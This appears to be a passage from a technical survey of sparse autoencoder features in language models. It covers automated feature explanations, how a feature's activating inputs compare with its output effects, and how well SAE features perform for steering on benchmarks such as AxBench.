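By this count, 45 to 51% of features are well explained, and most failures come from the SAE rather than from the language models that wrote the explanations. Better prompts would not help explain a feature whose examples share no pattern.

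These totals are rough, because each researcher assigned a final category to only about 100 features by hand. To check the labels, a co-author and a language model went through 233 features more slowly. Kim and colleagues compared the labels using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, with rare and common categories weighted equally. Labels assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, and those from the classifiers scored 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features include many difficult cases, so the classifiers may have done better on the rest.

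When Kim and colleagues combined the judgments of all three researchers, the macro-F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.36 for a rule that used only automatic measurements. The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. But the rule leniently accepted an average score above 0.35, even though guessing scores about 0.5, so the comparison probably understates how well automated scores can perform.

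Testing features one at a time cannot reveal some failures. One feature in this SAE fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature's explanation is accurate, and one of the researchers noticed the arbitrary division only when comparing the two sets of examples.

The noisy activation category may also be too broad. DECODE shows researchers what activates a feature but not which tokens the feature promotes, so a feature such as A/0/341, which is easier to explain by the mathematical nouns it promotes, could look noisy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features best described by their outputs may need a separate category.

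### Explanations from a feature's direction

All the methods so far need examples of text that activates each feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone. The model reads a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At one layer, the method adds the feature's direction to the residual stream at several tokens of the prompt:

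h′ = h + 0.2 n d

where h is the vector at one of these tokens, n is the average length of such vectors and d is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The later layers learn to turn the altered vectors into an explanation.

A language model learned to explain features from up to 48,000 Neuronpedia explanations that had passed a quality check by another language model. The test measured how often its explanations of new features agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, agreed on 52.3% of 1,000 features whose Neuronpedia explanations had passed the same check, 56.1% of another 1,000 whose explanations had passed a stricter check, and 80.5% of 200 features that the SAE's training prioritizes. Before training, the model agreed on at most 2.5% of the features in any set.

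These percentages apply only to features that already had a good explanation. They also measure agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations, which can be wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's is "forever". The token with the highest activation is always "forever", so the trained model's explanation is at least as good.

The results show that a feature's direction contains a good deal of information about which inputs activate it, even though the encoder determines those inputs. They are weaker evidence about outputs, because the training explanations came from activating text and the model learned to describe inputs. The method also works less well late in the network. At layer 53, with half as much training data, agreement on the two sets of 1,000 features was about 25%.

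### Putting both kinds of evidence in one prompt

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt from November 2026 that gives the language model evidence about inputs and outputs together, as Anthropic's did in 2023. The paper studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The SAEs have about a million features each. To find out what each expert specialises in, the researchers had GPT-5.5 explain up to 2,000 features for each of 128 experts at the layer they studied most closely.

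The prompt gives GPT-5.5 five top examples for each feature and five chosen at random from the other places the feature fires. Zhuo and colleagues added the random ones because top examples were often nearly identical, which led to explanations that described only their surface pattern. The prompt also lists the ten tokens the feature promotes most and the ten it suppresses most, calculated with the logit lens. It includes the feature's layer, with guidance that early features tend to describe inputs and late features tend to describe outputs. Explanations of output features start with "Say" or "Don't Say", as in "Say closing parenthesis".

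GPT-5.5 can also answer "Uninterpretable" if neither kind of evidence shows a pattern. Requiring an explanation for every feature encourages invented explanations, such as those that Heap and colleagues collected for features of random transformers. One of those features fires on the name "Stark", but its explanation is about people or things that have authority over something.

GPT-5.5 rates its confidence in each explanation as high, medium or low, based on the evidence it has just read. Bills, Paulo and their colleagues instead score an explanation by testing it on new text. The promoted tokens can't be used as an independent check on the explanation, because they are part of the prompt. If the examples and the tokens point to different meanings, the prompt instructs GPT-5.5 to use whichever is clearer and not to force them into a single explanation, so a short label may describe only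 what activates a feature or only what it promotes.

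## Do a feature's inputs and outputs tell the same story?

A feature's inputs and outputs often differ, because a language model reads one token and predicts the next. At the word "primary", activations in the early layers mostly identify the word itself. By the last layer, they have to produce high logits for likely next tokens, such as "school". A feature can come from any point in between. Even in Anthropic's one-layer model, the journal-citation feature fires on "pone" and raises the logit of a full stop.

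*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer 8 feature of a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary". The top tokens in its logit lens list are all spellings of that word, such as "Primary" and "PRIMARY". But when the researchers raised the feature far above its normal level on the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly. The later layers apparently responded to the feature as they would to the word "primary". The logit lens skips those layers, so its list showed only the word that activates the feature.

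A feature's output can mean either the tokens on its logit lens list or the tokens that become more likely when someone changes the feature and runs the rest of the model. For the "primary" feature, only the logit lens list matches the top examples. Studies of how often inputs and outputs match don't all use the same definition of output.

### Three sources for a description

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes words related to war. Neither its inputs nor its outputs describe the feature well alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

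The researchers compared descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from three kinds of evidence:

- Top examples: the passages on which the feature is most active.
- Vocabulary projection: the top and bottom 50 tokens on the feature's logit lens list.
- Token changes: the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most, on average, when the feature is pinned at a high value on 32 random passages.

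Only the token changes include the response of later layers.

They then tested each description against the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. They scored each sentence by the feature's highest activation on any token, and the description passed if the first five sentences had a higher average score.

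For the output test, the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature held at each of four values. The researchers chose the values by how far they shifted the next-token probabilities, so that the shift was similar for every feature. They did the same with two other random features. GPT-4o mini then read the description and all three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that came from the described feature. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

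These are the pass rates for residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

| Evidence | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token changes | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three kinds in one prompt | 66.6% | 64.9% |
| All three descriptions joined together | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Top examples were better evidence of a feature's inputs and vocabulary projection was better evidence of its outputs, but top examples still carried some information about outputs. If the judge guessed whenever it couldn't tell, the 49.2% pass rate for top examples would mean it recognised the right texts for about 24% of features. The same calculation gives 35% for vocabulary projection and 50% for the joined descriptions.

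Putting all three kinds of evidence into one prompt raised the pass rate by 8 to 10 points on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that some of the gain on the input test may come from length, because a longer description gives Gemini more words to use in its sentences and a single activating token can be enough to pass.

In SAEs trained on GPT-2's MLP layers, features' inputs and outputs had much less in common. Descriptions based on vocabulary projection passed the input test for only 6.3% of those features, compared with 39.7% for descriptions based on top examples. On the output test, no single kind of evidence scored more than about five points above chance. The GPT-2 results were noisier than those for the other models, so the exact numbers deserve less weight.

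Tokens from the output side can also lead to inputs that activate a feature. The researchers took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that had never fired in Neuronpedia's sample and built prompts from the tokens that vocabulary projection and token changes had picked out. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP ones. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was a single token after the start-of-text marker. Many residual-stream features may therefore promote the same tokens they detect, as the "primary" feature does according to its logit lens list. But the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some successes may be due to chance, and Neuronpedia's sample is small enough that some of these features were probably just rare.

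### A comparison of 100 features

To find out how often the two ends match, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the descriptions of 100 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Half of the features came from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. For each one, they compared the description based on top examples with the one based on vocabulary projection, and sorted the pairs into four groups:

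- Similar (41%). One feature's top examples and promoted tokens both concern genres of storytelling.
- Composition (23%). The two descriptions cover different aspects of the feature and make a fuller description together. One feature fires on political events and milestones, and promotes words for days, weeks and months.
- Abstraction (23%). The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the examples do. One feature promotes tokens related to birdwatching and ornithology in general.
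- Different (13%). The descriptions have no clear relation. One feature fires on mentions of notable places, organisations and events, but its tokens suggest self-reflection and purpose.

With 100 features, the margin of error on the 41% is about ten percentage points either way. The researchers also considered only descriptions that had passed both tests. If a description based on top examples had to pass the output test too, the sample would leave out many features whose input and output descriptions differ, and the share of similar pairs would be lower among all features than in the sample.

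The "similar" group has another weakness, because it relies on vocabulary projection, which is the logit lens. For example, the "primary" feature would probably count as similar, although its measured effect is to promote "school".

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues measured how often a feature's inputs and outputs match. They checked whether each feature's logit lens list matches the tokens that activate it, and separately whether the list matches the effect of raising the feature's activation. They use "input features" for those that mainly capture patterns in the text and "output features" for those that mainly influence what the model writes.

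Both of their scores use L, the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's logit lens list. For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences on which the feature fires strongly and noted the token with the highest activation in each:

input score = (activating tokens that are in L) / (all activating tokens)

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large increase in the feature's activation. In each run they found the token from L that the model ranked highest and calculated

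P = (1 − r/V) × p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in P. The rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% of its value. On a neutral prompt P starts near zero, so the output score is close to the probability that the best-placed token from the list reaches after the change.

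The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list consists of forms of "hair", and at a moderate strength it led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The output score tests whether the logit lens predicts a feature's effect, so a feature with a low score can still have a large effect. The "primary" feature changed the text drastically at high strength, but towards a word that isn't on its list.

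The researchers scored 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 in the smaller and 4,200 in the larger. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and the researchers suggest they have intermediate roles.

The high input scores in early layers may partly reflect Gemma's shared embedding matrix, which tends to put the current token at the top of an early feature's logit lens list. Many early features in Llama also recognise tokens, but Liu and Deng found that almost none have a readable list. These features would therefore get low input scores.

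Few features had high values for both scores. Arad and colleagues don't give a percentage, but most features in their scatter plot lie close to one of the axes. The exceptions, which they call hybrid features, often promote a word that goes with the one they detect. One activates on "contact" and, when amplified, makes the model write "lenses". Another activates on "mission" and leads to "statement". Both words in each pair are on the feature's list, so both scores are high even though the feature detects one word and promotes another.

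### Choosing features to steer with

People who want to steer a model towards a topic usually look for a feature whose top examples are about that topic. The layer pattern suggests this often selects features with the wrong effect. Arad and colleagues therefore tried leaving out features with low output scores.

When no features were filtered out, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Requiring an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4. With a minimum of 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some improvement was guaranteed, though, because this measure counts tokens from the same list the output score uses.

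AxBench is a fairer test. In this benchmark, a language model judges whether steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the user's instruction. On the larger Gemma 2 model, requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, on a scale that goes up to 2. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published for SAEs. Compared with the paper's own results without selection, the improvement was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

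Liu and colleagues found no such gain when they applied the same filter to the smaller Gemma 2 model. They used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering strength, so they couldn't tell which difference explained the result.

### Describing the link

Liu and colleagues built an agent that writes separate explanations of what activates each feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. Their running example is a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", so a label that mentioned only cats or only cuteness would be incomplete.

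The agent gets its output evidence by raising the feature in passages where it is already active, usually at the token where it is strongest. It keeps the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. A language model then marks which of them fit the output description, and the description's score is

(total rise of promoted tokens that fit − total fall of suppressed tokens that fit) / total rise of all promoted tokens

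Suppose raising the cat feature adds 3 to the logit of "cute", 2 to "lovely" and 1 to "the", and subtracts 1.2 from "fierce". The description "affectionate words" fits "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Adjectives" fits those two tokens but also "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.2)/6, or 0.63. Subtracting for suppressed tokens discourages overly broad descriptions. A description needs at least 0.5 to pass. A language model separately rates the explanation of how the feature's inputs and outputs are linked from 1 to 5, and the explanation needs at least 4 to pass.

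The researchers ran the agent on 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Only 8% of its first attempts passed on all three counts. After up to ten rounds of revision, 80% did. For 215 features, the input and output descriptions both passed, and a language model sorted these by how the two ends relate, with the researchers reviewing the results:

| Relation | Share | Fires on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
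| Shift: different meanings with an identifiable link | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| Equivalent: the same core concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Break: no established link | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The inputs and outputs were therefore not equivalent for 70.7% of these features. Some of the shifts are expected from next-token prediction. For example, a feature that fires on "get it right" promotes "first", as in "get it right first time". Others look more like associations. One feature fires on currency terms and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican", and another fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "cruel".

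The boundaries between the categories are unclear. A shift needs only an identifiable connection, and a language model can find one between most pairs of topics, so the true share of features with no real link may be higher than 7%. Shifts are also hard to distinguish from equivalent pairs. One feature published as a shift fires on legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes". Its inputs and outputs are about as closely related as construction materials and "mortar".

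Two of the paper's authors, both experienced with SAEs, rated 40 features without seeing the automatic scores or each other's answers. One rater's judgments of whether the explanation of the link between a feature's inputs and outputs was plausible matched the automatic pass or fail for 95% of the features, and the other's matched for 92.5%. But the two raters agreed on the category for only 70% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.576 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

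Those last two numbers imply that the raters would have agreed on about 29% of the features by chance. Two people who use three categories in the same proportions agree by chance at least a third of the time, so the raters must have used them in different proportions. So the share of features counted as equivalent depends partly on who sorts them.

### Why 29% and 41% measure different things

Liu and colleagues compared features' inputs with logit changes after an intervention and found 29.3% of features equivalent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared inputs with logit lens lists and found 41% similar. Because the comparisons differ, the gap doesn't mean that the studies disagree. Liu and colleagues note that in early layers the logit lens often lists the same tokens that activate the feature. Such a feature can look similar in the logit lens comparison and shifted in the intervention comparison.

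The two studies also use different categories. In the later study, an equivalent pair has to express the same core concept, and sharing a broad topic isn't enough. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had separate groups for abstraction and composition, which the later study would have had to divide among its three categories. Their total would rise from 41% to 64% if every abstraction counted as equivalent, but it would fall if some of the similar pairs shared only a topic.

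The features also differed, with half of the earlier sample coming from MLP layers and all of the later one from the residual stream. The later study's agent could revise its descriptions several times before anyone compared them, which makes them more precise and perhaps easier to tell apart. Both studies found that most features' inputs and outputs don't simply match, even though they selected features with good descriptions.

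### What a label from top examples can claim

If a label such as "tourism" comes from a feature's top examples, it means that the feature is strongly active on passages about tourism. Its weaker activations may be on other topics, and it may miss some passages about tourism. The label also doesn't show that raising the feature will make the model write about tourism in general. For the layer 12 feature that Liu and colleagues studied, the tokens promoted most were names of particular destinations.

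Fitting a feature's inputs better does not make a label more reliable about the feature's output. Arad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues in which scores for how well explanations fit the inputs correlated weakly and negatively, on average, with the features' causal role. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about finding features. Researchers find them by observing activations but use them by intervening, and a stronger signal in the observations need not mean a larger effect from the intervention.

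The effect can even be the opposite of what the label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on its top examples. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Strongly raising the feature reduced that to zero. At half that strength, the model tended to answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

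Top examples give some indication of a feature's effect, since descriptions based on them passed the output test more often than guessing would. They are a reasonable way to choose which features to test. But anyone who plans to steer with a feature has to increase its activation and read what the model writes. A label that describes both inputs and effects, such as "fires on tourism, promotes destinations", needs evidence for each.

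## Does changing a feature have the same effect in every context?

In Anthropic's one-layer model, ablating a feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction wherever it fires. In deeper models, later layers can process the same feature differently depending on the rest of the text, so the feature may promote different tokens in different passages.

### Why one layer makes effects uniform

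Suppose a feature with activation f adds f × w to the residual stream, and r is everything else in the residual stream at that token. Layer normalisation divides by σ₁ when the feature is present and by σ₀ when it is not. If U stands for the fixed linear steps that lead to the logits, ablating the feature changes the logits by

−(f / σ₁) U w + (1/σ₀ − 1/σ₁) U r

The first term is always a multiple of the feature's logit weights, so only its size varies with the context. The second term depends on r, so its direction varies too, but it is zero if removing the feature leaves σ unchanged. The first term seems to dominate in practice, since ablating the Arabic-script feature had the effects expected from its logit weights.

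In a deeper model, later MLPs and attention blocks also respond to the feature. In the logit-lens example, a later MLP added (−2, 3, 0, 0, 0) to the toy feature's direct effect of (2, 0, 0, 0, −1) per unit of activation. If the neuron that produces this addition fires only when another feature is active, the toy feature promotes token 2 in texts where that other feature is active and token 1 elsewhere. Attention adds more variation, because what a later attention head copies to the current token depends on the preceding words.

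### Measuring agreement between contexts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a feature's effects vary across contexts. For each context in which a feature was active, they ran the later layers once on the SAE's full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction with that feature ablated. They subtracted the first set of logits from the second to get a vector Δ with one entry per vocabulary token, then tested whether a feature's vectors from different contexts share a direction.

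Their main measure is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts:

C = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ_{i≠k} cos(Δ_i, Δ_k)

where n is the number of contexts. Here is the toy feature in three contexts, with the later neuron responding only in the third:

| Context | Activation | Change in logits after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | (−3, 0, 0, 0, 1.5) |
| 2 | 0.5 | (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) |
| 3 | 1 | (0, −3, 0, 0, 1) |

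The first two vectors differ in length but not in direction, so their similarity is 1. Each has a similarity of only 0.14 with the third. The mean is (1 + 0.14 + 0.14)/3, or about 0.43. Hoang and colleagues counted a feature as having a single direction only if this mean was at least 0.80, so this feature would not qualify.

A low mean can have several causes. If ablation in the third context had changed the logits by (3, 0, 0, 0, −1.5), the mean would be −0.33, even though all three vectors lie on one line. The researchers therefore also tested for effects that point in opposite directions along one line, effects that form a few clusters, and effects that vary within a few dimensions. They labelled a feature diffuse if its effects spread over many dimensions without fitting any of these patterns. Some features didn't meet the criteria for any label, including diffuse.

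### Two kinds of feature

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. The SAEs were an ordinary ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka SAE, which is a variant of TopK trained to reconstruct the activations from smaller subsets of its features as well as from the full set.

Hoang and colleagues expected features that carry a fixed piece of information, such as a country, to have more consistent effects than features that support an operation, such as copying. To find features of the second kind, they used four tasks:

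- Copying: the model reads a sequence of random words and, when the sequence recurs, has to write the word that followed it the first time.
- Word labels: the prompt pairs certain trigger words with a label, and the model has to give the label when the triggers appear among unrelated words.
- Rules: the prompt states rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them to a new name.
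- Translation: the model has to translate a word after seeing several examples. This task also relies on vocabulary the model already knows.

They kept features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of the prompts the model got right, and also checked that this held across different families of prompts. This left 239 features, counting a feature once for each task for which it qualified.

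Factual features were tested with edits like the one Korznikov and colleagues used to make a model place Paris in Japan. The factual group is the set of features that an algorithm chose for such edits.

The table shows how many features of each kind received each label.

| | Copying, labels, rules and translation, all SAEs | Factual, ReLU | Factual, TopK | Factual, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
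| Features with enough contexts | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Single direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Two directions on a line, or clusters | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No label | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Few features in any group had effects that lay along a single direction. Factual features had more orderly effects, though, and for 14% to 36% of them the effects varied within a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and another language more likely in the next, depending on the phrasing.

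Of the 80 labeled operation features, 74 were diffuse. The translation features don't explain this result, since 49 of the other 55 were also diffuse. It is hard to say how common diffuse effects are overall because 159 features have no label, but those features also failed the test for a single direction.

The algorithm selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE for the factual group, about a fifth of the dictionary. With so many features, the group probably includes some that aren't specifically about the countries of cities. Of the 12,900, 5,185 had too few usable contexts to analyse.

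### How a feature can matter without favouring fixed tokens

The operation features are important to the model even though few have a consistent direction. Hoang and colleagues ablated all the features selected for a task at once, on prompts the model had answered correctly. For the word-label task, ablating nine features of the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average over 20 such sets. None of the nine selected features had a single direction. Three were diffuse, one varied within a few dimensions and five had no label.

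Removing the selected features hurt performance more than removing the controls for every task and SAE, though sometimes only slightly. On copying, removing the five features from the ReLU SAE lowered accuracy to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. These tests removed whole sets of features, so they don't show that any one feature was necessary.

A feature can be important even if it doesn't push the logits in the same direction in every context. Copying is an example. Suppose a prompt contains the words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five, so the correct next word is "enlarged". A feature for copying whatever came next last time would raise the logit of "enlarged" here and of some other word in the next prompt. If each context had a different answer and the feature raised only that answer's logit, the feature would help the model every time,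 even though every pair of effects would have a similarity of zero.

If a feature promotes tokens that come from the prompt, a list of promoted tokens calculated from its direction can't describe what it does. It would be better to describe the operation the feature performs and measure the change in the correct answer's logit. Labeling the feature's effects "diffuse" doesn't confirm that it works this way, since a feature with random effects would get the same label.

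Some features support several tasks. Four of the TopK SAE's five copying features are also among its nine word-label features. None of the features selected for the four tasks appeared in the factual group from the same SAE.

### How far the result extends

These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE size, with at most 64 contexts per feature. The prompts were highly structured. In ordinary text, a model may copy and recall facts within the same sentence, and a feature's effects could vary either more or less than in these prompts.

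The similarity measure gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, which also made the correlation between logit weights misleading for the journal-citation feature. A feature could therefore get a low score even if it raised the same few plausible tokens in every context.

Hoang and colleagues argue that a fixed direction may be a poor way to control operations such as copying. However, they tested only ablation, which removes a feature's natural activation. Steering often sets a feature to many times its natural activation, which can overwhelm the rest of the context. The feature's effects might then be more uniform across contexts, but less like its normal role.

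The effect of steering can also change within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They had the model read a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the classifier ranked the non-factual answers above the factual ones on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" Its results on general science questions stayed roughly the same. Steering along such a direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. These directions came from labelled examples, not an SAE, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs also assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout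 a context.

### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested how well activating examples predict the effects of steering, using 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and political views. The researchers steered with each feature at several strengths and gave the model multiple-choice tests of bias, political opinion and general knowledge.

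Steering any of the 29 features by a factor between −5 and 5 did little harm to general knowledge. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. The effects below all used factors within this range.

Some effects matched the labels. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced that share by 47 points. But the anti-abortion feature also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration, so a reader of its top examples would not have predicted this effect.

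Another feature fires on discussions of gender bias. Raising it increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature's label, "gender bias awareness", might suggest that it would make the model less biased. The activating text shows that the feature responds to the topic, but not whether it makes the model's answers more or less biased.

Steering with a feature can have off-target effects even if the SAE hasn't mixed up two concepts. Views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in what people write, so steering a model towards one view may also move it towards the other. In a limited comparison, Anthropic found that changing the model's views with a prompt had about as many side effects as steering with features. The study also tested only 29 features out of millions. The researchers steered the model while it processed the question as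 well as while it answered, so some of the changes may come from how the model interpreted the question.

Raising either the "neutrality and impartiality" feature or the "multiple perspectives and balance" feature tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories tested, and the second did so without lowering accuracy on the bias test.

### Simple methods against SAE features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other steering methods on a much larger set of concepts. It used 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while being steered to include the concept in its responses. Five of the instructions were used to choose the steering strength and the other five to test it.

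A language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of concept, instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a score of 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1), or 1.5.

The benchmark also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

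| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

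The lowest nonzero score a response can get is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one response in six succeeded even minimally on all three counts. Subtracting average activations did better, unlike in Templeton and colleagues' comparison on seven concepts.

The last two rows of the table show that choosing a feature by how well it detects a concept, rather than by its label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

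Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to the labels, which often describe single tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Those labels mostly come from activating examples, so the benchmark tests a feature together with a description of its inputs. A feature that steers well towards something its label doesn't mention would still score badly.

### Does better selection close the gap?

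Arad and colleagues replied that most of the gap comes from choosing the wrong features. When they chose features with their output-score filter, SAEs scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 of the larger Gemma model, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, but not at layer 20, where it scored 0.630. Prompting still scored much higher than both methods, at about 1.07 on each layer.

This comparison favours the SAEs. Each concept in the benchmark has one feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the SAEs' average, while the other methods are averaged over all 500 concepts. The filter identifies features that work, but it doesn't supply better features for the concepts it drops.

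Other selection methods may work better than filtering by output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next tokens, and this gave higher steering scores in all three models tested. Liu and colleagues also report better results on AxBench from selecting features with their interpretation agent than from using output scores.

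Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". For each forum, they removed features with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature. In several forums, the steering scores were about as high as LoRA's in the original benchmark, though prompting still did better.

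Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This supports using input evidence, since features that closely matched a tag on real posts usually steered towards that tag as well. But the tags were simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, which also made prompting work better, and keeping only the best matches again left out the harder concepts. The same approach did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

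The responses Jørgensen and Hansen published show how much the result of steering depends on the prompt. With an alcohol feature raised, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. With a China feature raised, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The automatic judge also made mistakes, such as giving no credit for the concept when an ornithology feature led the model to describe Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird".

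The features that score highest on a selection test may not be the best ones to steer with alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that using only the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour gave suboptimal steering across several tasks. Because an SAE can split a concept into several features, the paper suggests including related features with similar directions.

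Selecting a feature also can't ensure that changing it helps on every prompt. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) changed single SAE features while a model answered multiple-choice questions. Some changes corrected wrong answers, but others made right answers wrong or replaced one wrong answer with another. When the model's original answer was wrong, changing a selected feature corrected it 0.189% of the time, compared with 0.058% for random active features.
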